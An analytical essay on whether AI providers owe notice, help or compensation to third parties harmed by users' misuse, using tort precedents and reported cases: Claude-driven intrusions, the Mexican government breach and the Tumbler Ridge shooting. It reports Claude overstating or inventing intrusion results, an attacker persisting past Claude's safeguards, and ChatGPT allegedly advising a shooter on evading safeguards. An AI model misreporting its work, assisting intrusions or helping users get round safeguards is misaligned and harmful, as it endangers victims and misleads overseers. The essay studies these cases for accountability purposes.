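# What AI providers owe to third parties harmed by their users' misuse

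## The parties, the three possible duties and what a provider can see

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large AI models on computers they control. People use these models through a chat website or through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Some people use the models to harm others. Suppose a man with a paid account directs a model to break into a small clinic's patient database. The model runs for two hours, generating commands and processing the results, and by the end the clinic's name and web address appear dozens of times in the company's logs. The clinic has never dealt with the company and does not know that anything has happened. Must the company tell the clinic, help with the repairs, or pay for them? Existing law gives partial answers, mostly through rules that legislators and judges made for other businesses.

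The provider is the company that runs the model and gives others access to it. The man is the user, and would be even if he had stolen his access. The clinic is a third-party victim, meaning someone who is harmed by a user's misuse and has no contract with the provider over that use. The provider's terms of service, which settle much between the provider and the man, therefore settle nothing between the provider and the clinic. The clinic's patients are also third-party victims, but they are harder to reach because their names may never have passed through the model.

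### Notice, assistance and compensation

A provider might owe a third party notice, assistance or compensation. Notice would mean telling the clinic that someone tried to attack it, or that an attack succeeded. Assistance is help beyond notice. For the clinic, this could mean indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as network addresses, that an organisation can use to check whether an intruder got in) or an employee who answers questions. For a woman whose photograph a user has turned into a sexual image, it would mean taking the image down. Compensation is money for the harm.

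Each of these duties can exist without the others. A provider could owe only notice of an attack that no reasonable filter would have stopped. It could owe compensation for an attack that ended before any warning could have helped. The woman in the photograph already knows what has happened to her, and she may want the image removed but have no wish to sue. To give notice, a provider has to identify the victim quickly, while compensation can wait until the victim comes forward with proof.

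### What a provider can and cannot see

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs on nearly all use of its API for up to 30 days. These may contain the user's prompts, the model's responses and the output of classifiers, programs that sort text by the kind of harm it may involve. Under its rules, the company can keep the logs longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or "any third party from harm", which could include a case like the clinic's. It also holds account details, billing information and usage statistics.

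An agent is a model that acts through other software by making tool calls. The model outputs a request, such as to run a command or open a web page, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. Requests and results therefore both pass through the provider's computers, even when the program runs on the user's own machine. The provider whose model the clinic's attacker used would hold the commands and the replies. It would not see what else was happening on the clinic's network, whether commands that seemed to work had actually worked, or what the attacker did with the records afterwards. Outside services that the model calls keep their own records under their own rules.

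Account and payment data do not always lead to the attacker either. An API key works like a password to a customer's account, and intruders have used stolen keys in attacks. The account is then in another victim's name. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports such thefts from business customers and adds that they are hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour.

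Many business customers do not want to be monitored. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider discards prompts and responses once it has processed them. Anthropic makes exceptions for legal obligations and for combating misuse, and it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. A provider with only those results might know that an account triggered a hacking alarm on a certain night but have no record of whom the user was attacking. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes that the company retains images of suspected child sexual abuse for manual review under every contract, because American law requires it to report such material.

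The terms of these contracts changed twice in 2026. In June Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even from customers who had previously had none. Its reason, given in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, was that some misuse, such as a data extortion campaign, shows up only across many requests. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that they could not store confidential material this way. By September Anthropic had dropped the requirement, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Under the new system, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage; Anthropic's software scans them, and the customer's staff review whatever it flags. In August OpenAI announced a similar system, in which its employees learn only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses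 to share more.

Under either system, a provider can know that an attack is under way without knowing that the target is a clinic. The customer gets the details. This makes sense when the customer is a bank whose key a criminal has stolen, since the bank wants to cut off the thief's access. But the clinic then depends on the bank to tell it about the attack.

When a cloud company resells access to a model, the records of its use may be held by the cloud company and not the developer. Amazon offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon stores and processes any retained traffic itself and does not share it with the models' developers. Some developers require human review as a condition of access to their models, but AWS's *Data retention* specifies that Amazon's staff carry it out and the developer does not see the content.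 Microsoft likewise does not give OpenAI access to the prompts that Microsoft's customers send to OpenAI's models. In these arrangements Amazon or Microsoft is the provider, because it runs the model. If a victim hears that an attacker used Claude and writes to Anthropic, Anthropic may have no record of the attack.

If the man had downloaded an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy and run, there would be no provider to write to. Ramakrishnan says in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a developer that hosts its model can watch how people use it, change its behaviour and suspend accounts, while one that has released the files cannot.

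### From a line in a log to a known victim

The clinic's name can be in the provider's logs without anyone at the company being aware of it, because usually nobody has read them. Anthropic states that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it retains under its 30-day rule, that human review happens only through a controlled path, such as an automated flag, and that a tamper-proof record captures every access. The unreviewed log is therefore the lowest stage of a provider's knowledge.

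An automated flag comes next. Microsoft describes a process in which algorithms look for signs of recurring abuse, the system may then select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs, and another AI model reviews the sample by default, with human reviewers involved where necessary. A flag can still be wrong, because clinics hire people to test their defences, and the commands in an authorised test can look exactly like those in a real attack. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as breaking its rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, so it may hold the scores without the text for some of that time.

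A provider has actual knowledge of a particular misuse once a human reviewer confirms it, because its staff then know about it. At Microsoft, authorised employees review flagged material and confirm or correct the automated classification. Before a reviewer confirms the misuse, a court could at most find constructive knowledge, which means that the provider should have known, given what a reasonable company would have checked. The case for constructive knowledge is much stronger if a serious flag sat unopened for three weeks than if the misuse was one line among billions that no classifier picked out. For customers approved for what it calls modified abuse monitoring, Microsoft neither stores prompts for review nor has people read them, so it may never gain actual knowledge in this way.

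A reviewer who is sure about the misuse may still not know who the victim is, or whether there is one. Several clinics may share a name, the network address may belong to a hosting company with thousands of customers, and the attack may have failed at the last step. Confirming a victim means matching the log to a real organisation and finding out whether the intruder got in, which often requires asking the organisation. If a duty of notice begins only once the provider has confirmed a victim, the provider may need to warn the organisation to get that confirmation.

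### Negligence, and the line between harming and failing to help

Tort law lets one person sue another for harm without relying on a contract. As Ramakrishnan reads American law, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. To win a negligence claim, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and that the breach caused a kind of harm for which courts award damages.

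The clinic's claim could fail on any of these. Leaving a serious flag unread might well be a breach. But if the man copied the records in the first ten minutes, and even a diligent reviewer would not have opened the flag until the next morning, the delay did not cause the harm. Damage is a less obvious obstacle. Ramakrishnan points out that American negligence law protects people against purely financial loss and emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. A clinic that has lost money, or a woman humiliated by a fake image, could therefore lose a case that someone with a broken leg would win.

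Duty is the hardest of the four, because people generally have no legal duty to rescue strangers or to control what others do. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (Kruger, 2021), the California Supreme Court stated this rule with the usual examples of a passer-by, who need not help a drowning person or the victim of a mugging. The most common justification is individual freedom. Another is that no workable rule could decide whom to blame when fifty people might have helped and none did. English judges reach a similar result by asking whether the defendant made matters worse or merely failed to confer a benefit. *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (Leggatt and Burrows, 2024) illustrates this with two fire brigade cases. In Hampshire a brigade turned off a building's working sprinklers, the fire spread, and the brigade was liable. In London a brigade attended some fires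 that were already out and left without inspecting the premises next to them. A fire later broke out there, but the brigade was not liable because the owners were no worse off than if the brigade had never come.

One exception is that a person who chooses to come to another's aid may have to do it carefully. Another is that a special relationship can create a duty, either because it gives the victim a right to expect protection or because it gives the defendant the ability to control the dangerous person. Examples include employer and employee, innkeeper and guest and, most famously, therapist and patient. In *Brown*, three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued the national taekwondo body and the US Olympic Committee. An appeal court let the claim against the taekwondo body proceed because that body had registered the coach, disciplined him and finally banned him. The court dismissed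 the claim against the committee, which could regulate only the taekwondo body. The state's supreme court approved this method of reasoning without deciding whether the lower court had applied it correctly. It added that judges who find a special relationship must still weigh factors such as foreseeability, the burden on the defendant and the availability of insurance.

A provider that can suspend an account looks a little like the taekwondo body, and a developer whose model Amazon resells looks more like the committee. The comparison is limited because a banned coach loses his access to the athletes, while a banned user can open another account or switch to another model the same evening.

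If the provider's own conduct raised the risk, Kruger explains, the ordinary duty of care applies with or without a special relationship, and the proper question is whether the defendant's "entire conduct" created a risk of harm. This question is difficult when an AI carries out the attack. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and then personally empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet, and finds it implausible that the developer should pay simply for having released the model. American courts have likewise held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. In the clinic case, however, the man supplied a goal, and software on the provider's computers generated the commands one after another. Unlike a car that has left the dealer's lot, the hosted model stays on the provider's machines, and the provider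 can stop it at any step.

Under the English test, much depends on how a court describes the provider's activity. Leggatt and Burrows compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had never begun the activity, taken as a whole. A driver who parks on a hill without applying the handbrake therefore makes matters worse, even if the failure is on one view only an omission, because the driver brought the car there. If the provider's activity is running agents for paying users, leaving the flag unread is like leaving the handbrake off. If its activity is watching for crime, the provider is more like the London fire brigade. The first description seems to fit better where the agent carried out the attack, since the provider was monitoring its own product and had never offered to guard the clinic. The provider can still make a serious argument that the man chose to commit the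 crime, and that without this model he would have used a downloaded one, leaving the clinic just as badly off. The second point may be true of a skilled intruder but not of a beginner. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse indefensible, but leaves open how far their liability should go.

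## Intrusions carried out with Claude, and who told the targets

Anthropic has described real cases that resemble the invented example of the clinic. Its threat intelligence team investigates people who misuse its Claude models, and published accounts of its findings in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. These reports, which Anthropic publishes voluntarily, contain a great deal about the attackers and very little about whether anyone warned the organisations under attack. In February 2026 a small security company announced that it had discovered a large intrusion in Mexico, also carried out with Claude. Because somebody else brought that case to Anthropic's attention, it can be compared with the attacks Anthropic found itself.

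### The 2025 reports

The main case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) is that of a criminal who stole data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run commands inside the victims' networks, sort the stolen files, work out how much to demand from each victim and draft the ransom notes. Demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, and the notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours.

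Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity, and shared technical indicators with "key partners" to help prevent similar abuse. Particle News' *Anthropic details AI driven extortion spree as it tightens safeguards on Claude* also lists authorities among the recipients. Neither source mentions the 17 targeted organisations as recipients.

An extortion victim at least learns of the attack, because the attacker writes to it, but it has no way to check the attacker's claims. The notes listed the data supposedly stolen and promised to delete it on payment. A hospital with two days to decide whether to pay would want to know how much of the list was true, and Anthropic's logs could have helped it find out. A public report comes too late for that decision. The Hacker News (2025) dates the campaign to July, so most of the deadlines had presumably passed by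 the time Anthropic published in August.

Victims of espionage don't receive a ransom note that would alert them to the intrusion. In the same August report, Anthropic describes a Chinese user who spent nine months using Claude against Vietnamese infrastructure and appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic added monitoring and shared intelligence with "relevant authorities", but did not say which country's. If those authorities were American, the Vietnamese companies may have learned of the intrusions late or not at all.

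Anthropic reported more contact with targets in its next case. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people stepping in mainly to approve the next stage. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the following ten days, its investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, coordinated with authorities and "notified affected entities as appropriate". Anthropic also says it shared information with "impacted entities where appropriate".

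The report contains nothing more about warning the targets, so it is unclear whether "affected" covers all 30 organisations or only the handful, whether targets heard on the first day or the tenth, and whether they received a list of machines to check or a general caution.

An intruder can remain in a victim's network after the provider bans the account. Anthropic found evidence suggesting that the group had handed its access to victims' networks to other teams, which could carry on without Claude. Only the victim can shut those teams out, and it has to know about them first. Anthropic was well placed to help because Claude had kept organised notes on each network, recording the services it found, the credentials it collected and the data it took. A victim's own security staff might need weeks to reconstruct such a record.

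The notes were unreliable, however, because Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally made them up, for instance by claiming to have credentials that did not work. If Anthropic had forwarded the notes unchecked, it would have alarmed some organisations about break-ins that never happened. Anthropic probably spent some of the ten days checking, since it writes of having "validated" the successful intrusions. But an organisation does not need proof of a break-in to start looking for one. Some technology companies already send people a standard warning when state hackers have targeted them, whether or not the attack worked. A similar message in the first day or two, giving the times and the systems involved, would have let all 30 targets search their own records while Anthropic continued its investigation.

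### One mention of victims in September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it believes it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services", by which it seems to mean disclosure to the public, governments and other companies. For the intrusion cases as a group, it says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

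Direct contact with victims is mentioned once, in an account of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data in bulk and demanding money to keep it private. In that case, Anthropic "engaged government authorities, industry partners, and victims" to remediate the threat. Remediation usually means repair, so some of these victims may have received help as well as notice.

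| Case | Organisations involved | Whom Anthropic reports telling |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign (August 2025) | At least 17 | "Key partners" |
| Vietnamese infrastructure (August 2025) | Number not given | "Relevant authorities" |
| GTG-1002, Chinese espionage (November 2025) | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Authorities, industry partners, and affected entities "as appropriate" |
| ShinyHunters affiliates (September 2026) | Several direct targets and thousands of their customers | Authorities, industry partners and victims |
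| GTG-20006, Russian espionage (September 2026) | More than 20 targets | General statement only |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking group (September 2026) | About 50 targets | General statement only |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminal (September 2026) | About 30 AI companies, plus earlier victims in travel and finance | General statement only |
| GTG-50029, French-speaking hacktivist (September 2026) | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | General statement only |

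The missing statements do not prove that Anthropic failed to warn victims. Authorities may have passed its warnings on, some victims may have asked for privacy, and the law limits what evidence a provider can share. The reports are also written for security specialists, who care more about the attackers' methods than about who was notified. Still, Anthropic included victims in one list of recipients but left them out of the general statement that covers every intrusion in the report. The simplest reading is that it contacted victims in some cases and had no fixed practice. Readers cannot calculate a notification rate from these reports, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and novel, and even for the ShinyHunters victims it does not say how many it contacted, how long it took or what evidence it supplied.

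Anthropic also published indicators of compromise for several operations. This amounts to a public notice that can reach victims whom no investigator has identified, but it is slow. The hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic published the indicators in September. The GTG-1002 report included no indicators.

Victims elsewhere in the September report are often individuals, who may be harder for a provider to reach. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 personas played by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep the conversations going. Anthropic told other AI companies, as well as Apple and Google, whose stores carried the apps. It does not mention telling the people who used the apps, and it may have been unable to, since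 the studio presumably held their contact details. A notice sent through Anthropic's customer would have gone to the studio running the fraud. Apple and Google were in a better position to reach the people who had downloaded the apps.

Surveillance by governments poses a different problem. One user linked to Chinese security agencies got Claude to produce guidance naming ten private citizens for "control", a category that included coercive questioning and close monitoring of their movements. Another searched for Uyghurs in Syria who might be open to recruitment and singled out those with family still in Xinjiang. Anthropic banned the accounts and says it shares information from such cases with industry partners and authorities as appropriate. But the danger to these people came from the authorities at home. Even a direct warning could expose someone whose messages the police were reading,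 so a duty to notify targets would need to allow a safer route, such as through a human rights group that already knows the person.

### The target, its customers and everybody in the files

Harm from one intrusion can spread to many organisations, as it did in the ShinyHunters cases. According to Anthropic, one affiliate broke into an online software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its business customers. The same affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which can give access to an account without a password, from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. In another case, the attacker took data from thousands of customer organisations through a single software vendor.

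The targeted organisations held records on large numbers of people. The affiliates took hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records from a technology provider, and reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also claimed they could change the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. There might be several companies between a driver with one of those chargers and the provider whose model the intruder was using.

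If the model copied the data one customer at a time, the provider's logs may name the software company's customers as well as the company itself, and the provider could know which customers were affected before the company did. If the provider told only the company, the 200 customers would have to rely on a business that is under extortion and has reasons to keep quiet. Telling the customers directly would mean sending them news about their supplier that the supplier has not confirmed. A sensible compromise would be to tell the company first and give it a short deadline to notify its customers, perhaps a day where login tokens are involved.

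How soon a warning must arrive to be useful depends on who receives it. One attacker went from first access to bulk theft at a software company within hours. Another used a single stolen token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A human reviewer is unlikely to send a warning in time to stop attacks that fast. But a warning the next day can still help the customers cancel stolen tokens before the thief has used them all. The people in the files can replace a payment card, but a national identity number is hard to replace.

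The owner of a stolen API key is also a victim, and the easiest to find. ShinyHunters affiliates stole API keys during their intrusions and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which they breached. The hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month and hid the traffic among the owners' legitimate requests. Owners may be billed for the attackers' usage, and anyone tracing the attack will see their names first. Anthropic stresses that all of these keys came from customers' systems and none from its own.

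These owners are Anthropic's customers, so the company knows how to reach them and has a commercial reason to do so. It does not report when it told them. Prompt notice to a key's owner also protects third parties. If the owner had cancelled the key in the first week, the attackers would have needed another way to run their work against the retail chain. They might well have found one, since GTG-50020 switched automatically to a victim's keys whenever it obtained them, but each change slows an attacker and gives the provider another chance to notice.

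The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including users' political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns, and combined them with older stolen data on a dark web site. Visitors to the site could search by name for people connected with a political movement. A warning might help those people take precautions at home, but it would come too late to keep their politics private.

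### What happened in Mexico

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the Mexican intrusion while looking for traces that hackers leave online. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), some of what Gambit found was publicly accessible, including long conversations in which an attacker had used Claude against Mexican government systems. Gambit announced its findings on 24 February 2026. It first thought the campaign had lasted about a month from December. In its full report, Gambit said the campaign had ended in mid-February and hit nine government organisations, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

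The organisations Gambit named included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. Gambit counted 150 gigabytes of stolen data. The largest item was 195 million taxpayer records, and Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* adds 15.5 million vehicle records with names, addresses and number plates. Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants, so the taxpayer figure cannot be a count of living residents and may include companies, duplicates and the dead. SOCRadar reports that the exposed material also included health information and sensitive details about victims of domestic violence, who may be in danger if their addresses leak.

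Several agencies disputed the account. The electoral institute said it had identified no breach or unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco said only federal networks were affected. SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the claim. The national digital agency declined to comment on the breaches. Mexican officials had announced in December that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, but it is unclear whether those were the same breaches.

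Gambit's figures warrant caution. The company published its research as it launched publicly and announced $61 million in funding, and its evidence came largely from the attacker's side. If Claude exaggerated its successes for this attacker as it had for GTG-1002, some of the thefts may be smaller than reported. However, Gambit asked Dragos, a company that specialises in the security of industrial systems, to assess the attack on the water utility, and Dragos analysed some 350 items from the intrusion. An agency that has found no sign of an intruder may also not have looked in the right place. The campaign seems well established, but the amount taken from each agency is less certain.

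Anthropic's representative told reporters that the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. The representative said that the attacker had kept trying until they got past Claude's safeguards, and that Claude still refused some requests after that. Anthropic added that Claude Opus 4.6, one of its latest models at the time, contained probes that could disrupt such misuse. OpenAI, whose models the attacker had also used, said that it had identified the attempts, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts and valued "the outreach from Gambit Security". In Claims Journal's account of these replies, neither company mentioned contacting a Mexican agency. Anthropic's September 2026 report also leaves the case out of its case studies, although it covers the period of the campaign.

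Gambit held back its full technical report until 10 April, more than six weeks after the first announcement, to give the affected organisations time to respond. That is much closer to what one might want from a provider, though Gambit had already named the agencies publicly in February. It also found an expert for the victim whose failure could have cut off a city's water. On the public record, Gambit, which had no contractual tie to the attacker, did more for the victims than either of the two providers whose models the attacker used.

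### What a warning could have prevented, and when

The earliest possible warning was in late December. The attacker first asked Claude to test the tax authority's defences, supposedly as part of a programme that pays people for reporting security flaws. When the attacker added instructions to hide the work, Claude called them "red flags" and objected. Anthropic's computers therefore held the target's name and Claude's objection from near the start of the campaign. This was not actual knowledge, because nothing suggests that an employee had read the exchange.

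Requiring a warning every time a model refuses a request would be unreasonable. Students and honest security testers trigger refusals too, and an agency that received thousands of false alarms would stop reading them. The case for a warning became much stronger when Claude stopped refusing and began running commands on government networks, thousands of them by Gambit's account. A company monitoring for serious misuse could reasonably have flagged that sequence within days and had someone review it. The reviewer would still have had to judge the attacker's claim that this was an authorised test, but the tax authority would have known whether it had authorised one and could have settled the question with one reply.

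If Anthropic had warned the tax authority and banned the accounts at the turn of the year, it could have made the later intrusions slower or less likely. The attack on Monterrey's water utility took place in January, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. The warning alone would not have protected the utility, which was perhaps not yet a target. The attacker seems to have chosen some targets along the way, asking Claude which other agencies held identity records, so Anthropic would have had to send another warning as each new target appeared in the logs.

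Anthropic had investigated and banned the accounts by the time of Gambit's announcement, so it had actual knowledge by 24 or 25 February at the latest. Neither company has said when Gambit first contacted Anthropic. If Gambit's dates are right, the campaign had ended about ten days before the announcement, so notifying the targets then could no longer prevent the theft, but it could still limit the damage. Gambit found evidence that the attacker had exploited at least 20 specific weaknesses, which other intruders could use until somebody repaired them. Thomson Reuters reports that the attacker had also pursued private keys for Mexico's electronic signature. If any were stolen, the authorities could cancel them before someone signed documents in a taxpayer's name.

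It is harder to tell when OpenAI learned of the intrusions. It said it had identified the hacker's attempts, but not whether it had done so before hearing from Gambit. If its systems caught them in January, it could have warned the agencies then. If it learned of them from Gambit, its first opportunity was in February, which is also the latest date for Anthropic's. OpenAI said that its tools refused the hacker's requests, but Gambit reported that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on moving through networks and on the chances of detection. This difference affects what OpenAI could have told the agencies, because a refused request shows only that somebody had an agency in mind, while a request the model answered may show how far the intruder had already got.

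Each provider had only part of the record. Small Wars Journal (2026), reporting on Dragos's analysis, describes Claude as the main tool for planning and carrying out the intrusion at the water utility, while OpenAI's models did analytical work, including processing collected material. On that account, Anthropic would have had most of the commands, so it could have told an agency that someone was inside its network without knowing how much he had taken. OpenAI may have had some of the data they returned, and might have recognised it as government data without knowing how anyone got it. Gambit saw both the commands and the data because it had the attacker's own files.

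A provider that waits to warn targets until it knows everything about an intrusion may therefore never warn them. Anthropic probably had enough information for a first warning, and OpenAI's records could have supplied evidence later. The companies exchange information in other cases. Anthropic found a political influence operation in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI, and it shared its findings about the dating apps with other AI companies. If Anthropic and OpenAI had compared their records in January, they might have connected the two halves of the Mexican campaign before Gambit did.

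The people in the stolen records would still have depended on the agencies. A woman whose address was in a domestic violence file could expect little help from an agency that denied losing the file, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could plausibly have written to everyone in 195 million tax records. The most either company could have done for her was to give the agency evidence specific enough to check, such as a server name, the time of a transfer and a sample of the file listing.

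## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the duty to warn

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the town's secondary school, where she killed five students and a teacher and injured around two dozen other people before killing herself. Eight months earlier OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police. In most of the intrusions carried out with Claude, the provider could identify the target from its logs, while the attacker could hide behind a stolen key. OpenAI, by contrast, had an account it could report but perhaps no particular person to warn.

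### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February that an automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. According to her letter, human reviewers then considered whether Van Rootselaar had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The company banned the account but did not refer her because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referral. Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI says it discovered this one only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted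 law enforcement.

OpenAI has therefore admitted several facts that a claimant would normally have to prove: its staff reviewed the account, concluded that the user had broken the rules, and considered calling the police. This means the staff had actual knowledge of the misuse, but whether they also knew that the user was dangerous is in dispute.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* mentions two such recommendations, both allegedly rejected. In complaints filed in September, plaintiffs added that the investigators had been overruled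 by the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by the political strategist Chris Lehane. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. Kwon said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. He does not deny, in the statement Bond quotes, that the investigators recommended a referral.

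The parties also disagree about what ChatGPT did. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* describes a 90-page complaint that details the conversations. Mother Jones had already reported in September that the chatbot advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards. *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026) covers filings, made public in December, that quote the chats. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. By its count, the chatbot refused over 1,800 of her requests and urged her over 500 times to seek professional help.

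Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026 for negligence and for aiding and abetting the shooting. On 2 September, thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed similar suits, bringing the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation. The province and the local school board filed their own suit on 21 September. Officials told Weichel (2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*) that any proceeds would support the town and help build a new school.

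### What *Tarasoff* requires

The nearest precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court decided when a psychotherapist must act on a patient's threat. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts the facts. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors he intended to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors decided he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police. The police found him rational, got him to promise to stay away from her, and released him. He later killed her, and her parents sued the doctors and the police.

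The court held that a therapist has a special relationship with a patient, which can create a duty to protect others. The duty arises once the therapist determines, or should have determined, that the patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable person. The therapist must then use reasonable care to protect that person, which can mean warning her, calling the police or taking some other step. The claim against the campus police failed because the court found that they had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff. Although they had questioned Poddar about the threat, their knowledge of the danger did not create a duty.

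The decision remains controversial, and American states differ on the duty. Lior counts 29 that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit it, and four that recognise no such duty. California put the rule into a statute in 1985. Since a 2013 amendment, therapists there meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

### OpenAI in the therapist's place

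OpenAI denies that it has the duty of "a psychotherapist whose patient makes a serious threat against a readily identifiable person". Its position does differ from that of a therapist, who agrees to treat a particular patient, meets that patient face to face and has trained for years to judge what patients mean. OpenAI lets almost anyone open an account, and its staff look at a user only when software flags one. A therapist can also try to have a dangerous patient confined, while OpenAI can only cut off a user's access to ChatGPT.

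The plaintiffs can answer that specialists did assess Van Rootselaar. If the investigators' job was to judge whether users would hurt people, and they judged that she might, they did part of what Poddar's doctors did. But the campus police also assessed Poddar, and they had no legal duty to Tarasoff. A court that follows *Tarasoff* closely would therefore want some tie between OpenAI and the user beyond the review. The plaintiffs might point to her months of conversation with the company's product, which, by OpenAI's own figures, included messages urging her to get help. No employee took part in those conversations, though, and it would be a considerable step for a court to hold that software can form a therapist's relationship on a company's behalf.

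The law sometimes requires a person who volunteers to protect others to do so carefully, and OpenAI had volunteered to screen its users for violence. But people in Tumbler Ridge did not know about the screening and gave up no other protection because of it. They resemble the London building owners whom the fire brigade left no worse off. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe" and told the public that it guarded against the product's known dangers. This could help show that people relied on the company, but a general assurance about safety is much weaker than a promise to call the police.

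Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, argues that one objection to *Tarasoff*, that warning a victim breaks a professional duty of confidentiality, is weaker for AI companies because they owe their users much less confidentiality than therapists owe their patients. This seems right as a description of current law. It is less convincing as a reason to impose a duty to warn, because many people tell a chatbot things they would tell a therapist, regardless of the law on confidentiality, and would feel the same betrayal if the company reported them.

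The plaintiffs can also make a claim that does not depend on a special relationship. If ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar plan the shooting or avoid detection, OpenAI's own conduct may have increased the danger, and the ordinary duty of care would apply. The 1,800 refusals only partly rebut this claim, because a model can refuse a request many times and then answer a reworded version. The number means little without knowing what ChatGPT did answer. The refusals also give the plaintiffs some support, because a company might reasonably take another look at a user who triggers hundreds of them. The strength of that argument depends partly on how many came from the second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting.

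OpenAI's argument about the last months is stronger. It says that after several cautious replies from ChatGPT, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the newer versions and would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. If so, a jury might doubt that anything ChatGPT wrote in the autumn contributed much to what she did in February. This evidence is irrelevant to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police in June.

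### "Credible and imminent"

The *Tarasoff* standard is whether a patient poses a serious danger. OpenAI's threshold in June 2025 was narrower because it required planning to be both credible and imminent. A person can be seriously dangerous eight months before an attack without being about to commit one. If a court adopts the *Tarasoff* standard, OpenAI cannot defend itself merely by showing that its reviewers followed its policy correctly. The jury would have to decide whether the policy itself was reasonable.

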